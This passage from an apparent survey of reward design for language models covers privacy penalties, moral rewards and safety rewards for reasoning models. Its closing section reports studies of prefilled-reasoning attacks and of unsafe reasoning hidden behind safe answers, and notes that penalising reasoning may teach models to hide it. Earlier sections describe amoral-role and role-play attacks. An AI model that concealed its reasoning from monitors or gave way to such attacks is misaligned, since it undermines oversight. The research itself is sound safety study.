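Bărbulescu and Triantafillou measure memorisation as the share of positions in a training text where the model's most likely next token, given the preceding text, is the real one. Even text the model has never seen scores well above zero, because much of language is predictable. GPT-Neo, an open model with 1.3 billion parameters, averages about 33% on unseen text.

DeMem (Kassem et al., 2023) uses reinforcement learning to reduce memorisation. According to *To Each (Textual Sequence) Its Own* (Bărbulescu and Triantafillou, 2024), the model receives part of a training text as a prompt and writes several continuations. Training favours those that least resemble the original, so the model learns to paraphrase.

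Dissimilarity to the training text is an imperfect measure of privacy. If the training text is "Anna Petrov's phone number is 555 0142", the continuation "You can reach Anna Petrov on 555 0142" differs in most of its words but still reveals the number. Strongly memorised text also provides little training signal for a policy gradient. If a policy recites a passage 99% of the time, all eight samples in a group will be recitations 92% of the time, and under GRPO such a group produces no gradient from the reward.

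Later tests suggest that average scores make forgetting look more complete than it is. Bărbulescu and Triantafillou trained a model directly to make 32 memorised passages less likely, stopping when their average score fell to the level of unseen text. Five passages still scored above 60%. Eight scored below 10%, which can also help an attacker who has access to the model's parameters. This experiment didn't use DeMem, but a policy gradient also maximises an average, so it can leave a few passages almost as well memorised as before.

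A harder test is whether an attacker can tell that a text was in the training data. *Inexact Unlearning Needs More Careful Evaluations* (2024) applied two forgetting methods, neither based on rewards, to fine-tuned language models. Its strongest attack was still correct at least 80% of the time for personal information. Even retraining without the text may not protect it if the attacker kept a copy of the old model. *Unlearned but Not Forgotten* (2025) compared the models from before and after such a removal. On one dataset, this more than doubled a measure of successful extraction relative to using the old model alone.

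### Telling the wrong person

For details in a conversation, the penalty has to depend on who receives them. A diagnosis may go to a patient's doctor but not to the patient's employer. The theory of contextual integrity defines privacy as information flow that follows the norms of its setting. *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) describes reinforcement learning that has a model reason about these norms and rewards it for following them. Training on only about 700 synthetic examples substantially reduced inappropriate disclosure on PrivacyLens, a benchmark of everyday tasks such as writing messages, and preserved the model's usefulness. So few examples may have been enough because the model had already learned many of the norms and mainly had to learn to apply them.

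Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Loyal Agents*, used GRPO to train models that act for a user in dealings with somebody whose interests differ, such as a landlord. The user's instructions include facts the model may share and facts that would weaken the user's position, such as the highest rent they would pay. A second language model plays the landlord. It doesn't see the secrets, but tries to reconstruct them from the response, and a judge compares its guesses with the truth. Secret i gets a score sᵢ of 0, 0.33, 0.67 or 1 for how fully the landlord recovered it, and a weight wᵢ of 1, 2 or 3 for its severity:

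L = Σ wᵢsᵢ / Σ wᵢ

reward = U − 0.5 L

U measures progress on the user's task, using the same four-step scale as sᵢ. This scorer can catch hints that a search for the secret itself would miss. For example, "We could stretch a little for the right flat" contains no figure, but the landlord can infer from it that there is room to negotiate.

In the two 8-billion-parameter models, leakage per response fell by 31 to 44 percentage points, and task utility rose by up to 11 points. Llama-3.1-8B, one of the two, started at 37% leakage, so it ended at about 6% or less. However, the penalty weight of 0.5 is low enough that a response that does the task perfectly but reveals every secret earns 0.5, while one that reveals nothing but has a utility of 0.33 earns only 0.33. Huang and colleagues partly guard against this by having the utility judge also consider whether the response protects the user's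 position. The landlord model stayed fixed throughout training, so a more capable one might recover more private information.

### Choosing what to send to another company

Hui, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy-R1*, apply a policy gradient to a different decision. A small model on the user's own computer keeps a request private but may answer it badly. A stronger remote model answers better, but its provider sees whatever it receives. The policy here is a small network that doesn't write the answer. It reads the whole request and sends each sentence to one model or the other, and the local model combines the results. PPO trains this router with the reward

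reward = G − λℓ²

G is 1 if a judge finds the final response at least as good as a strong remote model's response to the full request, and 0 otherwise. ℓ is the share of the request's personal details that reach the remote model. λ is normally 5.

Suppose a request contains five personal details. With λ = 5, the penalty is 0.2 points for revealing one, 0.8 for two and 1.8 for three. Since G is at most 1, the router can gain by revealing two details if the answer depends on them, but never by revealing three. With λ = 20, the penalty is 0.8 for one detail and 3.2 for two, so the router can gain only by revealing one.

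The table gives results on medical questions. Hui and colleagues had GPT-5 add invented names, dates and record numbers to anonymised conversations with doctors. The local model was Qwen2-7B.

| System | Responses as good as the target | Details sent to the remote model |
|---|---|---|
| Local model only | 60.1% | 0% |
| Remote model, details removed | 72.3% | 0% |
| PAPILLON (rewrites the whole request) | 76.2% | 18.5% |
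| Router before reinforcement learning | 71.0% | 3.0% |
| Router, λ = 1 | 90.1% | 15.5% |
| Router, λ = 5 | 88.4% | 12.0% |
| Router, λ = 10 | 84.7% | 5.3% |
| Router, λ = 20 | 79.2% | 1.2% |
| Remote model, full request | 91.5% | 100% |

With the default weight, reinforcement learning quadrupled the leakage. Supervised training had taught the router to keep every sentence with a personal detail on the local machine, and it then learned from the reward which details were worth revealing. With λ = 20, the router did better on both measures than it had before reinforcement learning.

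The leakage score only measures whether each listed detail appears in the text sent to the remote model. It therefore gives a clinic's street the same weight as a medical record number and leaves out any clue that isn't on the list. Severity weights and an opponent model, as in *Loyal Agents*, would address both problems but would require more calls to a scorer.

### The shape of the penalty

*Loyal Agents* uses a linear penalty, *Privacy-R1* uses a squared one, and *PrivAct*, described below, uses a square root. These shapes differ most for small leaks.

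| Share of secrets leaked | Squared | Linear | Square root | Full penalty for any leak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.32 | 1 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.71 | 1 |
| 100% | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A squared penalty is small for the first leak and adds more for each further one. It suits details that are fairly harmless alone but identify somebody in combination, such as a postcode, a birth date and a job. It also suits tasks that a model can't do without revealing something. A square-root penalty adds the most for the first leak, which suits cases where one disclosure does most of the damage, as when an employer learns that an employee is pregnant. But once the model has leaked half the secrets, leaking the rest adds only 0.29 to the penalty, compared with 0.75 under the squared version. A linear penalty suits details that each do separate and roughly equal damage.

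The shape of the penalty also affects how leaks are distributed across people. Suppose one policy reveals 10% of the details in each of ten requests, and another reveals everything in one request and nothing in the other nine. Linear penalties add up to 1 for both policies. Squared penalties add up to 0.1 for the first and 1 for the second, so they favour spreading leaks over many people. Square-root penalties add up to about 3.2 for the first and 1 for the second, so they favour concentrating leaks on one person.

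Hui and colleagues tested a linear penalty in their router. Quality was almost the same as with the squared penalty (88.1% against 88.4%), but the linear version sent more than 80% of the details in 16.2% of requests, compared with only 1.1% for the squared version. If both versions used λ = 5, sending 80% of the details would lose 4 points under the linear penalty and 3.2 under the squared one, and gain at most 1. A fully trained router should avoid that in either case, so the linear result is odd. Either the linear version had a smaller weight or training stopped well short of the optimum, and both possibilities would make the comparison less informative about the penalty's shape.

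### Making helpfulness depend on silence

In *PrivAct*, Cheng, Ye and colleagues (2026) use a reward in which helpfulness can't offset a leak, much like the gated rewards for chat models in an earlier section. They use the reward to pick the better response in each pair, then train on the pairs with DPO, which is preference training and not a policy gradient.

Their system has three stages. One model drafts a message, a second criticises the draft and a third writes the final version. For each task, the researchers sampled four drafts, four critiques of each draft and four final versions for each critique. In the main runs, the reward for a final version was:

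reward = b + (1 − b)H², if it leaks nothing

reward = −min(√L + H², 1), if it leaks anything

H is helpfulness from 0 to 1, L is the share of secrets leaked, and b is a constant. Among messages that leak secrets, more helpful ones get lower rewards. If a message leaks 10% of the secrets, its reward is −0.32 if it is useless and −1 if it is perfectly helpful.

The square root in the formula has less effect than it appears to. Cheng and colleagues treated responses with a reward of at least 0.5 as good and the rest as bad, then paired good with bad. A leaking message never scores above zero, so it always counts as bad, however much it leaks. The size of a leak can affect only the critic's training data, because a critique's value is the average reward of the four messages that follow from it. Consistent with this, exponents on L from 0.3 to 2 all gave less leakage and more helpfulness than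 the untrained system. The one setting that failed had a higher exponent on helpfulness.

The constant b has a clearer effect. The judge rates helpfulness as 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1. With b = 0, a leak-free message needs the top rating to reach 0.5. With b = 0.3, a rating of 2/3 is enough, and with b = 0.45, a rating of 1/3 is enough. Raising b thus teaches the model to accept safe messages that are less helpful. The table shows results on 99 PrivacyLens tasks, with ten responses to each.

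| Model | Responses that leak | Tasks with at least one leak in ten responses | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, untrained | 9.7% | 41.4% | 0.71 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, b = 0 | 12.1% | 47.5% | 0.82 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, b = 0.45 | 6.3% | 32.3% | 0.74 |
| Mistral-7B, untrained | 20.0% | 57.6% | 0.84 |
| Mistral-7B, b = 0.3 | 11.4% | 46.5% | 0.86 |
| Mistral-7B, b = 0.45 | 9.4% | 41.4% | 0.83 |

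With b = 0, the Llama system became more helpful but leaked more often than before training, even though the reward never favours a leak. With b = 0.45, it became more helpful and leaked less often. The paper's headline reduction of 12.3 percentage points is for the Mistral system at b = 0.3, measured against a competing system that leaked more than the untrained one. Measured against the untrained system, the reduction is 8.6 points.

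Mistral-7B was the judge for this table. GPT-4o rated the same outputs more strictly, but its ratings also showed an improvement for Llama at b = 0.45, with leaks falling from 13.5% to 9.9%. Results were mixed on ConfAIde, a second privacy benchmark not used in training. In free-form answers, the Mistral model trained for the final stage revealed a secret in 84% of cases, down from 95%, but the equivalent Qwen model stayed at 72%.

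### Removing clues to the author

Anonymising a text takes more than deleting names. In *AgentStealth*, Shao, Pu and colleagues (2025) give the example of a woman's post about her childhood in Durban, her work as a high school principal and travelling with her husband. They trained Llama-3.1-8B to rewrite such posts so that an attacker can't infer any of eight attributes, including age, income, occupation and relationship status.

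In the first stage, the model learned from examples both to anonymise texts and to infer attributes from them. In the second, GRPO improved the anonymiser, with the model from the first stage as the attacker:

reward = 0.5 × (1 if the attacker guesses wrong, otherwise 0) + 0.5 × utility

Utility is the average of three measures of how many words and phrases the rewrite shares with the original. The reward is 0.5 for an unchanged text from which the attacker guesses correctly, and also for an empty text that fools the attacker. A rewrite with a utility of 0.77, about the average in the test, earns 0.89 if it fools the attacker but only 0.39 if it doesn't, which is less than leaving the text unchanged. Training therefore pushes the policy back towards the original wording on posts where it never fools the attacker. A rewrite earns nothing extra for making the attacker less certain but still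 correct.

| Method | Attributes guessed wrongly | Overlap with original (BLEU) | Meaning, 1–10 | Readability, 1–10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Azure's redaction tool | 39.1% | 0.82 | 7.61 | 4.89 |
| Llama with a simple instruction | 50.4% | 0.85 | 9.36 | 9.83 |
| Llama, repeated attack and revision | 56.7% | 0.55 | 8.30 | 9.49 |
| AgentStealth, supervised stage only | 62.6% | 0.62 | 8.55 | 9.88 |
| AgentStealth, both stages | 63.7% | 0.63 | 8.62 | 9.89 |

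A strong attacker gets about 35% of personal attributes wrong on the original texts, and Azure's tool, which blanks out names and places, barely helps. AgentStealth does much better, but most of its gain comes from supervised training. GRPO added 1.1 points, which may be noise on 200 test texts. The attacker still identified more than a third of the attributes.

The loss of meaning is also larger than under the simple instruction. In the travel example, "my husband" first became "a partner", from which the attacker still inferred a relationship. The next version read "Travelling with others has been one of life's greatest joys", and the attacker's certainty fell from 4 to 2 on a five-point scale. As with detoxification, the sentence is still fluent but conveys less of what the writer meant, since it no longer describes a marriage.

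None of these measures captures personal style, so a rewrite can turn slangy, uneven prose into smooth standard English and still score highly for meaning and readability. Favourite phrases and punctuation habits can also identify an author, but the attacker tries to infer only the eight attributes, and the utility term rewards the policy for keeping the writer's original phrases. To hide authorship, a developer would need an attacker that matches texts to writers, and would have to accept losing more of the writer's voice.

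### Why a penalty gives no guarantee

A penalty makes leaks rarer without removing the information from the model. When training also uses a KL penalty, even a heavily penalised response keeps some probability, and an attacker can ask repeatedly. If each response independently has a 1% chance of leaking, an attacker who asks 100 times has a 63% chance of getting at least one leak. Tests also find only the leaks that their prompts provoke and their scorer recognises. Hui and colleagues therefore describe their router as a way to reduce risk and advise against using it where no leak is acceptable.

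Differential privacy offers a real guarantee for one of the three harms, the recitation of training data. It compares two runs of the same training procedure on datasets D and D′ that differ in a single record. For every set S of possible results, the procedure M must satisfy

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

A small ε means that adding or removing one record hardly changes what training is likely to produce, and δ is a small allowance for failure. Suppose an attacker starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that a record was in the data. If δ is zero, no attack on the trained model can raise that above e^ε/(1 + e^ε), which is 73% for ε = 1 and 98% for ε = 4. A formally valid guarantee can therefore still be weak if ε is large.

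The usual method for training a model privately limits the size of each example's gradient and adds random noise to every update. Wu, Inan and colleagues (2023) adapted PPO to this method in *Privately Aligning Language Models with Reinforcement Learning*. They assume in their privacy analysis that each PPO update depends only on a small random batch. They therefore train the reward model privately too, since otherwise every update would depend on all the comparisons used to train it. They also take one pass over each batch instead of the usual several.

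How much reward a model loses under private training depends on the task and on ε. For writing positive film reviews, GPT-2 Large reached an average reward of 3.20 with ε = 4, compared with 3.32 without privacy. With ε = 1, it reached only 0.71. The loss was greater for summarising posts according to human preferences. With ε = 4, reinforcement learning raised the large model's reward from 0.52 to 1.06, which is 57% of the gain from ordinary training, where the reward rose from 0.54 to 1.49. The medium model achieved about 25% of the usual gain and the smallest 20%. With ε = 1, all three models ended with lower rewards than they had reached after private supervised training. Wu, Inan and colleagues expect larger models to lose less, but they didn't have the computing power to test this.

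Noise can also go into the reward. *DP-RFT* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses PPO to train a model to write synthetic documents that resemble a private collection, such as medical abstracts, without showing it the originals. The reward is a synthetic document's average similarity to the private ones. Each similarity is capped at c, so one private document can change a synthetic document's total similarity by at most c. Across a batch of s synthetic documents, one private document can change the list of totals by a Euclidean distance of at most c√s. Noise in proportion to c√s therefore hides any single private document's influence.

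With c = 1, a batch of 64 and a noise multiplier of 10, the noise on each total has a standard deviation of 80. Dividing by the number of private documents to get the average similarity reduces this to 0.04 for 2,000 documents and 0.004 for 20,000, so protecting privacy distorts the average less in a large collection. In tests on four kinds of text, the synthetic documents were more useful for training other models than those from a method that only prompts a fixed model. Xu, Chen and colleagues report that this improvement narrowed the gap with private fine-tuning, which requires direct access to the private documents.

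These guarantees cover only the records in the private dataset, not what the model memorised before private training began. They protect a fact less well if it appears in many records, and they don't stop a model from repeating a secret that a user has just typed. To prevent this, developers still depend on penalties like those in *Loyal Agents* and *PrivAct*, or on keeping the secret out of the model's input.

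## Rewards for ethical conduct

Ethical conduct is harder to score than insults or leaked phone numbers, which detectors can find in the text, because the same words can describe a right act or a wrong one. For example, taking a bottle of pills is theft if the pills belong to a stranger, but not if a doctor prescribed them to the person taking them. Refusal is also a less reliable fallback, because someone who asks whether to report a friend's fraud gains nothing from it, and in a game or a negotiation, doing nothing has consequences too. Researchers have therefore tried scoring the act, its effects on everyone involved, or the model's stated reasons for it.

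### A conscience for text adventures

An early large test used 25 text adventure games from the 1980s, in which the player types commands and reads what happens. For *What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?*, Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues (2021) spent six months labelling the morally relevant events in the games' source code. They rated each harmful act from 1 to 3, with theft at 2 and murder at 3. The games' own points were a poor guide to conduct, since 17.2% of the actions that earned points in expert walkthroughs were immoral.

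The player was a small language model that proposed commands, plus a second network that chose among them. This network estimated each command's action value Q(c, a), the future score to expect after taking action a in situation c. The researchers kept their labels for testing. As a conscience they used a classifier trained on everyday moral judgements from a dataset called ETHICS. It read the word "I" followed by the command, and the researchers treated any command above a fixed score as immoral. They then tried two corrections:

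corrected reward = game reward − 0.5, if the action is immoral

corrected action value = Q(c, a) − 10, if the action is immoral

With the corrected reward, the agent has to commit the act and lose half a point before it can learn from the penalty, and a larger gain in game points can outweigh the loss. Subtracting 10 from the action value in effect bans the act from the start. The table also shows results for both corrections using the true labels instead of the classifier. Immorality is the sum of the degrees of all harmful acts towards others in one episode.

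| Correction | Immorality | Share of the game completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.13 | 3.68% |
| Reward, classifier | 2.15 | 3.68% |
| Action values, classifier | 1.90 | 3.64% |
| Reward, true labels | 1.26 | 3.64% |
| Action values, true labels | 0.13 | 3.52% |

The paper reports a 64% reduction from correcting action values, but its figures fall from 3.13 to 1.90, a reduction of 39%. Two games, Starcross and Moonmist, account for just over half of that reduction.

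With perfect labels, correcting the action values removed almost all the harm, so the classifier was the weak part of that method. Correcting the reward left a good deal of harm even with perfect labels. Safety terms for chat models also correct the reward, and they have the same weakness, because the penalty can discourage a harmful response only after the policy has produced one. But a reward arrives after the act, so it can reflect consequences that a classifier can't detect from the text "I take the pills" alone.

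Neither correction reduced the agents' progress much, but the agents completed less than 4% of a game on average. The expert walkthroughs, which avoid needless harm, had an immorality of 14.12 by the end. Winning these games apparently requires some harmful acts, so a stronger player would have to choose between avoiding harm and scoring points, which these agents rarely had to do.

### Moral payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma

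Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2024), in *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, wrote moral principles directly into the reward for a policy gradient, without a classifier. They used PPO to train Gemma2-2b-it, a small Google model, to play the iterated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, two players choose to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets 3 points, and if both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the cooperator gets 0. Defecting therefore earns one more point than cooperating in the current round, whatever the other player does.

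The prompt contained the payoff table and both players' previous moves. It called the moves "action1" and "action2", so that the model couldn't rely on text it had memorised about the game. The opponent was either a second learning model or a fixed strategy called tit-for-tat, which copies the other player's last move. Tennant and colleagues compared four rewards:

selfish reward = own payoff

duty-based reward = −3 for defecting after the opponent cooperated, otherwise 0

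utilitarian reward = own payoff + opponent's payoff

combined reward = own payoff + duty-based reward

The model received a separate penalty for any output other than one of the two moves. The next table, derived from the payoffs, shows the immediate gain from cooperating instead of defecting.

| Reward | After the opponent cooperated | After the opponent defected |
|---|---|---|
| Selfish | −1 | −1 |
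| Duty-based | +3 | 0 |
| Utilitarian | +2 | +2 |
| Combined | +2 | −1 |

The utilitarian reward is higher for forgiving a defector than for retaliating, because cooperating always adds 2 points to the joint total. The combined reward is higher for retaliating, and the duty-based reward is the same either way. These comparisons cover only the current round. Over many rounds against tit-for-tat, even a selfish player does best by cooperating, since steady cooperation earns 3 points a round and steady defection earns only 1 point a round after the first. Cooperation with tit-for-tat is therefore weak evidence of a moral motive.

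The models learned the moral strategies that their rewards encoded. A model that had first learned to play selfishly could unlearn that strategy when the researchers switched it to a moral reward. Tennant and colleagues then tested the models on four other games defined by payoff tables, and some of the moral strategies carried over to several of these games.

However, the transfer broke down in tests that swapped the two action names, reversed the payoff table or described the game in plain language. A model that had learned to treat cooperators fairly should do so whatever the moves are called, so the training had probably taught this one, at least in part, to prefer a particular word. The prompt may have contributed, because it asked which action would achieve the highest possible score, and the moral rewards trained the model to give answers that didn't fit that question.

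### Paying for the right vocabulary

A reward can also cover the reasoning that leads to a choice. *MoralReason* (An and Du, 2025) started from 680 dilemmas on which human annotators disagreed. In one, a soldier must decide whether to kill a wounded enemy who will soon be able to fight again. Claude Sonnet 4 reasoned through each dilemma under utilitarianism, duty-based ethics and virtue ethics, in which the right choice is the one a person of good character would make. Its choice under each framework became the label for that framework. For the soldier, the utilitarian label was to kill and the other two were to refuse.

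An and Du trained a separate copy of Qwen3-4B for each framework, using GRPO. A choice that matched the label earned 3 points, the opposite choice lost 1 and an unclear answer lost 3. Each word from a list associated with the framework added 0.3 points, up to a maximum of 2. An and Du argue that this bonus can't produce a model that merely sounds right, because a wrong choice with the full bonus earns 1 point and a right choice without any listed words earns 3.

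That holds when the responses in a group make different choices. If all four make the same choice, their rewards differ only because of the listed words they contain. Four right answers with one, two, three and four listed words would get advantages of −1.34, −0.45, +0.45 and +1.34. As the model gets better at choosing, its updates depend more often on word counts alone.

On 50 unseen dilemmas, the score for utilitarian choices rose from 0.21 to 0.96 and the score for duty-based choices from 0.21 to 0.66. The score for virtue ethics started at 0.59 and never improved. The scoring formula magnifies differences between the frameworks, so 0.96 doesn't mean that 96% of the choices matched. An and Du also used the same 50 dilemmas to pick the best checkpoint, which inflates the results. They report no run without the word bonus.

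### Judging moral reasoning

A language-model judge can assess an argument instead of counting its words. Singh (2026), in *Does Moral Reasoning Training Help or Hurt?*, returned to the prisoner's dilemma and compared a reward for moral actions with one for moral reasoning. The second was

reward = game payoff + 0.5 × reasoning score

Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the reasoning from 0 to 4. The criteria included fit with duty-based ethics and whether the reasoning supported the action.

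Each story in the test offered four choices, which Singh's group had rated for harm, deception, manipulation, selfishness and unfairness, with lower scores being better. Singh also tested the model on the stories with added instructions to adopt an amoral role. In the main experiment, Singh trained Gemma-2-27B five times with each reward, included such instructions in a quarter of the training episodes and tested it on 205 stories. Some runs received random rewards as a control.

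| Reward in training | Score without added instructions | Average rise with amoral instructions |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 0.060 | 0.175 |
| Random numbers | 0.062 | 0.168 |
| Moral actions | 0.041 | 0.045 |
| Moral reasoning | 0.045 | 0.030 |

Both moral rewards made the model much harder to corrupt. Practice with amoral instructions doesn't explain this improvement, because the randomly rewarded model had the same practice. Role-play as a named fictional character remained the weak point, raising the reasoning-trained model's score from 0.045 to 0.167.

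The table doesn't establish that the moral content of the judge's scores caused the effect. A judge that rewarded, say, clear and consistent writing might have had a similar effect, and Singh didn't test one. The result for moral actions is also puzzling, because the model already cooperated in over 95% of rounds before training, and only 10 of 3,040 sampled moves met the condition for a positive action reward. Singh suggests that rare rewards can still steer training, but acknowledges that checking this would require testing a sparse reward without moral content.

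Training improved the model's choices within stories but made it worse at judging whether a simple act is wrong. In a companion experiment, the 27-billion-parameter model's accuracy on 200 ETHICS questions fell from 78.0% to 66.5% under either moral reward. The model still answered in the required format, but its verdicts changed.

For a 2-billion-parameter model, the judge's scores barely varied, so the policy had almost nothing to learn from. Singh concludes that small models may pick up moral language without moral behaviour. Nobody has compared this judge's scores with human moral judgements, so even the larger model may have learned to produce what one AI system rates as good reasoning.

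### Decisive but pliable

De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026), in *Consistency Is Not Validity*, let the policy judge its own arguments. The Google DeepMind researchers took 156 dilemmas from classic novels and used a logic program to check that no action could satisfy both of the duties in conflict. Gemma-4 4B then wrote eight arguments per dilemma from an assigned ethical viewpoint. The same model compared all 28 pairs in both orders, and a preference that changed with the order counted as a tie. The researchers turned these results into a strength s for each argument, using a version of the Bradley–Terry model that allows ties:

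probability that i beats j = exp(sᵢ) / (exp(sᵢ) + ν exp(sⱼ)), where ν > 1

With ν = 2, two equally strong arguments each win a third of the time and tie a third of the time. An argument's advantage was its strength, adjusted for length, minus the average for the other seven.

The judge was reasonable to begin with. On 15,000 pairs of arguments, it gave a stable preference for about two thirds, and 78.5% of those preferences agreed with human ratings. But the policy mainly learned a style of wording. It used "must" and "should" more and "because" less, whichever ethical viewpoint it was arguing from. The reward favoured these words of obligation more strongly than any other stylistic feature the researchers tracked. The effects on new material were mixed.

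| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict changes when the two options swap places | 14.3% | 6.6% |
| Gives indirect advice | 25.5% | 6.2% |
| Sides with the narrator, whichever party tells the story | 45.3% | 44.0% |
| Accepts the user's framing of the problem | 5.2% | 7.5% |
| Picks the right moral for a fable | 56.5% | 53.4% |

After training, the model gave firmer verdicts but was no less likely to accept the user's framing. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues suggest that a policy rewarded for reaching verdicts adopts the easiest premise available, which is the one the user supplies. Using four worked examples in the prompt instead of training reduced order-dependent verdicts further, to 2.1%, but raised acceptance of the user's framing to 29.0%. The study covers one small model with one run per setting, and no human raters assessed the trained policy's arguments.

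### Whose morality

The main objection to all these rewards is that they settle contested moral questions with a single number that depends on the choice of data. For example, the Jiminy Cricket classifier comes from the ETHICS dataset. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei, 2026) reports that the dataset's short scenarios came from paid workers in the United States, Canada and Britain, and that its makers discarded items on which the workers disagreed. Discarding them makes the labels more reliable but removes the contested cases from the training data. When a policy produces such a case, the classifier still returns a score, and the trainer can't see that the score isn't based on a consensus.

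Alizadeh and colleagues tried to avoid human labels by searching for moral labels that, according to a pretrained model, are consistent and predictable from one another. The labels matched at least 81% of human judgements in a sample from Norm Bank, a large collection of everyday moral verdicts, and did better than ordinary prompting of chat models. This saves labour but doesn't resolve the objection, because the researchers still measured success by agreement with one population's verdicts, and consistent labels can still be one-sided.

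Using several scorers can at least make the disagreement visible. Dognin, Rios and colleagues (2024), in *Contextual Moral Value Alignment Through Context-Based Aggregation*, trained separate classifiers for care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity, then used PPO to train five copies of a 12-billion-parameter chat model, each with a different classifier's score as the reward. Depending on the value, 74% to 92% of responses conformed to it before this training and 92% to 99% did afterward. However, the study measured conformity with the same classifiers that supplied the reward. Those classifiers had learned to treat neutral conduct as acceptable, so a bland reply could score well on any value.

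Another model combined the five answers according to a user's moral profile, a list of weights for the five values. Suppose someone asks about a friend's fraud. One answer, to report it at once, scores 0.9 for fairness and 0.3 for loyalty. Another, to confront the friend first, scores 0.6 for fairness and 0.8 for loyalty. If these are the only two values and their weights add up to 1, the second answer scores higher as long as fairness has less than 62.5% of the weight. The user, rather than the developer, therefore decides the moral question by choosing the weights.

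Letting users decide how much weight each moral value gets is fairer on matters of personal conviction, but less convincing where other people bear the consequences. A user who gives no weight to the value of care would get advice that ignores whoever is harmed. Dognin and colleagues evaluated the combined answers only by word overlap with reference answers, which doesn't show whether users with different profiles received suitably different advice.

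Another reply is to state the ethical rules explicitly. Anyone can read the duty-based reward in the prisoner's dilemma and object to it, which nobody can do with a classifier's parameters. Supervised training can also use explicit rules. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) trained GPT-4o on moves calculated from formulas for a selfish and a moral player. But writing a rule down doesn't make it less contested. For example, the utilitarian and combined rewards favor opposite responses to a defector. Payoff formulas also only work where someone can count the payoffs. Rules for open conversation, like the written content policies in earlier sections, need a judge to interpret them.

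The objection is much stronger against one opaque score for every moral question than against penalties for acts that almost everybody condemns, because leaving out the moral term isn't neutral either. The adventure games rewarded players for harmful acts. MoralChoice, the dataset behind An and Du's dilemmas, separates scenarios with a clear answer from the 680 disputed ones. A developer could use this kind of division to apply the moral term only where people agree, and leave disputed cases to the user's stated values or to a balanced answer.

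### Telling a reason from a phrase

Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers that evaluate the ethical competence of language models and found that most test whether a model agrees with people about carefully chosen cases. A model could pass such a test by recognising familiar cases or by repeating the vocabulary that usually accompanies the right answer, so passing doesn't show why the model answered as it did.

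A better test changes one thing at a time. If a model keeps promises because promises matter, it should keep a promise however the user words it, and stop treating it as binding once the other person releases the model from it. Tennant and colleagues' models failed the first part of this test, since their behaviour changed when the actions were renamed. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues' model did better on the first part, since the order of the options affected it less, but it did badly on the second. In nearly half of the conflicts, it still sided with the narrator when the other party told the story.

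Moral action often requires a sacrifice that moral language doesn't, so another check is whether a model will accept a lower payoff to act ethically. *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (2025) tested current models in repeated games where the ethical move reduced their own payoff. The models often failed to make that move, even when the prompt spelled out the moral context. Running the same games before and after training with a moral reward would show whether the reward changed how often a model makes the ethical move despite the lower payoff.

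Singh took the average difference in internal activations between a model trained on moral reasoning and an untrained one, and added it to the untrained model at a single layer. This adjustment reproduced 83% of the average protection against amoral instructions, but little of the protection against fictional role-play. The adjustment is the same for every story, so it can't contain a judgement about any particular one. Much of what the model learned from the moral reward may therefore be a general resistance to amoral instructions that involves little weighing of each case.

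## Safety rewards in models that reason before answering

Most of the policies described so far answer at once or after a few sentences of argument. A reasoning model, such as DeepSeek-R1, first writes out its reasoning, which can run to thousands of tokens, and then gives a shorter answer. The reward usually comes only after the answer and applies to the whole response, so a safe answer reinforces whatever reasoning came before it. Developers have to decide whether the harm scorer should see that reasoning, and check that safety training hasn't made the model worse at hard problems.

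### Scoring the answer, the reasoning or both

A reward for the answer alone still trains the reasoning, but only indirectly. Let z be the reasoning and y the answer. Adding up the KL formula from the first section over all possible answers gives the ideal probability of a piece of reasoning:

π(z | x) ∝ π₀(z | x) × average of exp(r(x, y)/β) over the answers that the starting model writes after z

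Suppose a safe answer gets a reward of 1, an unsafe one gets 0, and β is 0.5. Reasoning that leads to a safe answer 90% of the time has its weight multiplied by 6.75, while the multiplier is 2.28 for reasoning that does so 20% of the time. The content of the reasoning matters only through how often it leads to a safe answer. A chain of thought that works out how to make a poison and then declines to share it has its weight multiplied by the same amount as one that declines from the start, if both lead to safe answers equally often.

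A model's reasoning and its answer often differ in safety. In *Beyond Safe Answers*, Yun, Kwon and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o judge the reasoning and the answer separately in a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model's responses to the StrongREJECT benchmark. In 25.2% of the responses, a safe answer followed unsafe reasoning. These made up more than half of all safe answers. An unsafe answer followed safe reasoning in only 1.3% of the responses. The mismatch matters most where users or other programs can see the reasoning.

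An attacker who can supply the first words of the reasoning can make the reasoning and the answer disagree on safety more often. Zhou, Zare Zade and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Mitigating Deceptive Safety Alignment in Large Reasoning Models*, tested this on five models. In a DeepSeek version of Qwen3-8B, the two disagreed in 2.6% of responses normally and in 33.2% under attack, although 88% of the answers were still safe. In OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, the rate rose only from 0% to 1.6%. Zhou and colleagues attribute the disagreement to rewards that score only the answer, and propose rewarding the reasoning as well. Their comparison can't establish the cause, because the five models differ in much more than their rewards.

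Scoring the reasoning makes the reward noisier. Yun and colleagues compared six scorers with human labels on 100 responses, and all six were less accurate on reasoning than on answers. The accuracy of HarmBench's classifier fell from 87% on answers to 63% on reasoning, and GPT-4o's fell from 90% to 85%. Penalising the reasoning text may also teach a model to hide unwanted reasoning rather than stop producing it.

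### The safety tax

The best-known evidence that safety training damages reasoning comes from supervised training, which uses no reward. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained three 32-billion-parameter reasoning models, all built on the same Qwen model, for five epochs each on 1,000 safety examples. They used two datasets, DirectRefusal, which pairs harmful questions with a short, fixed piece of reasoning and a refusal, and SafeChain, which contains long reasoning. The table shows the results for one model, s1.1-32B. The last column is the share of 1,000 harmful questions that drew a harmful answer.

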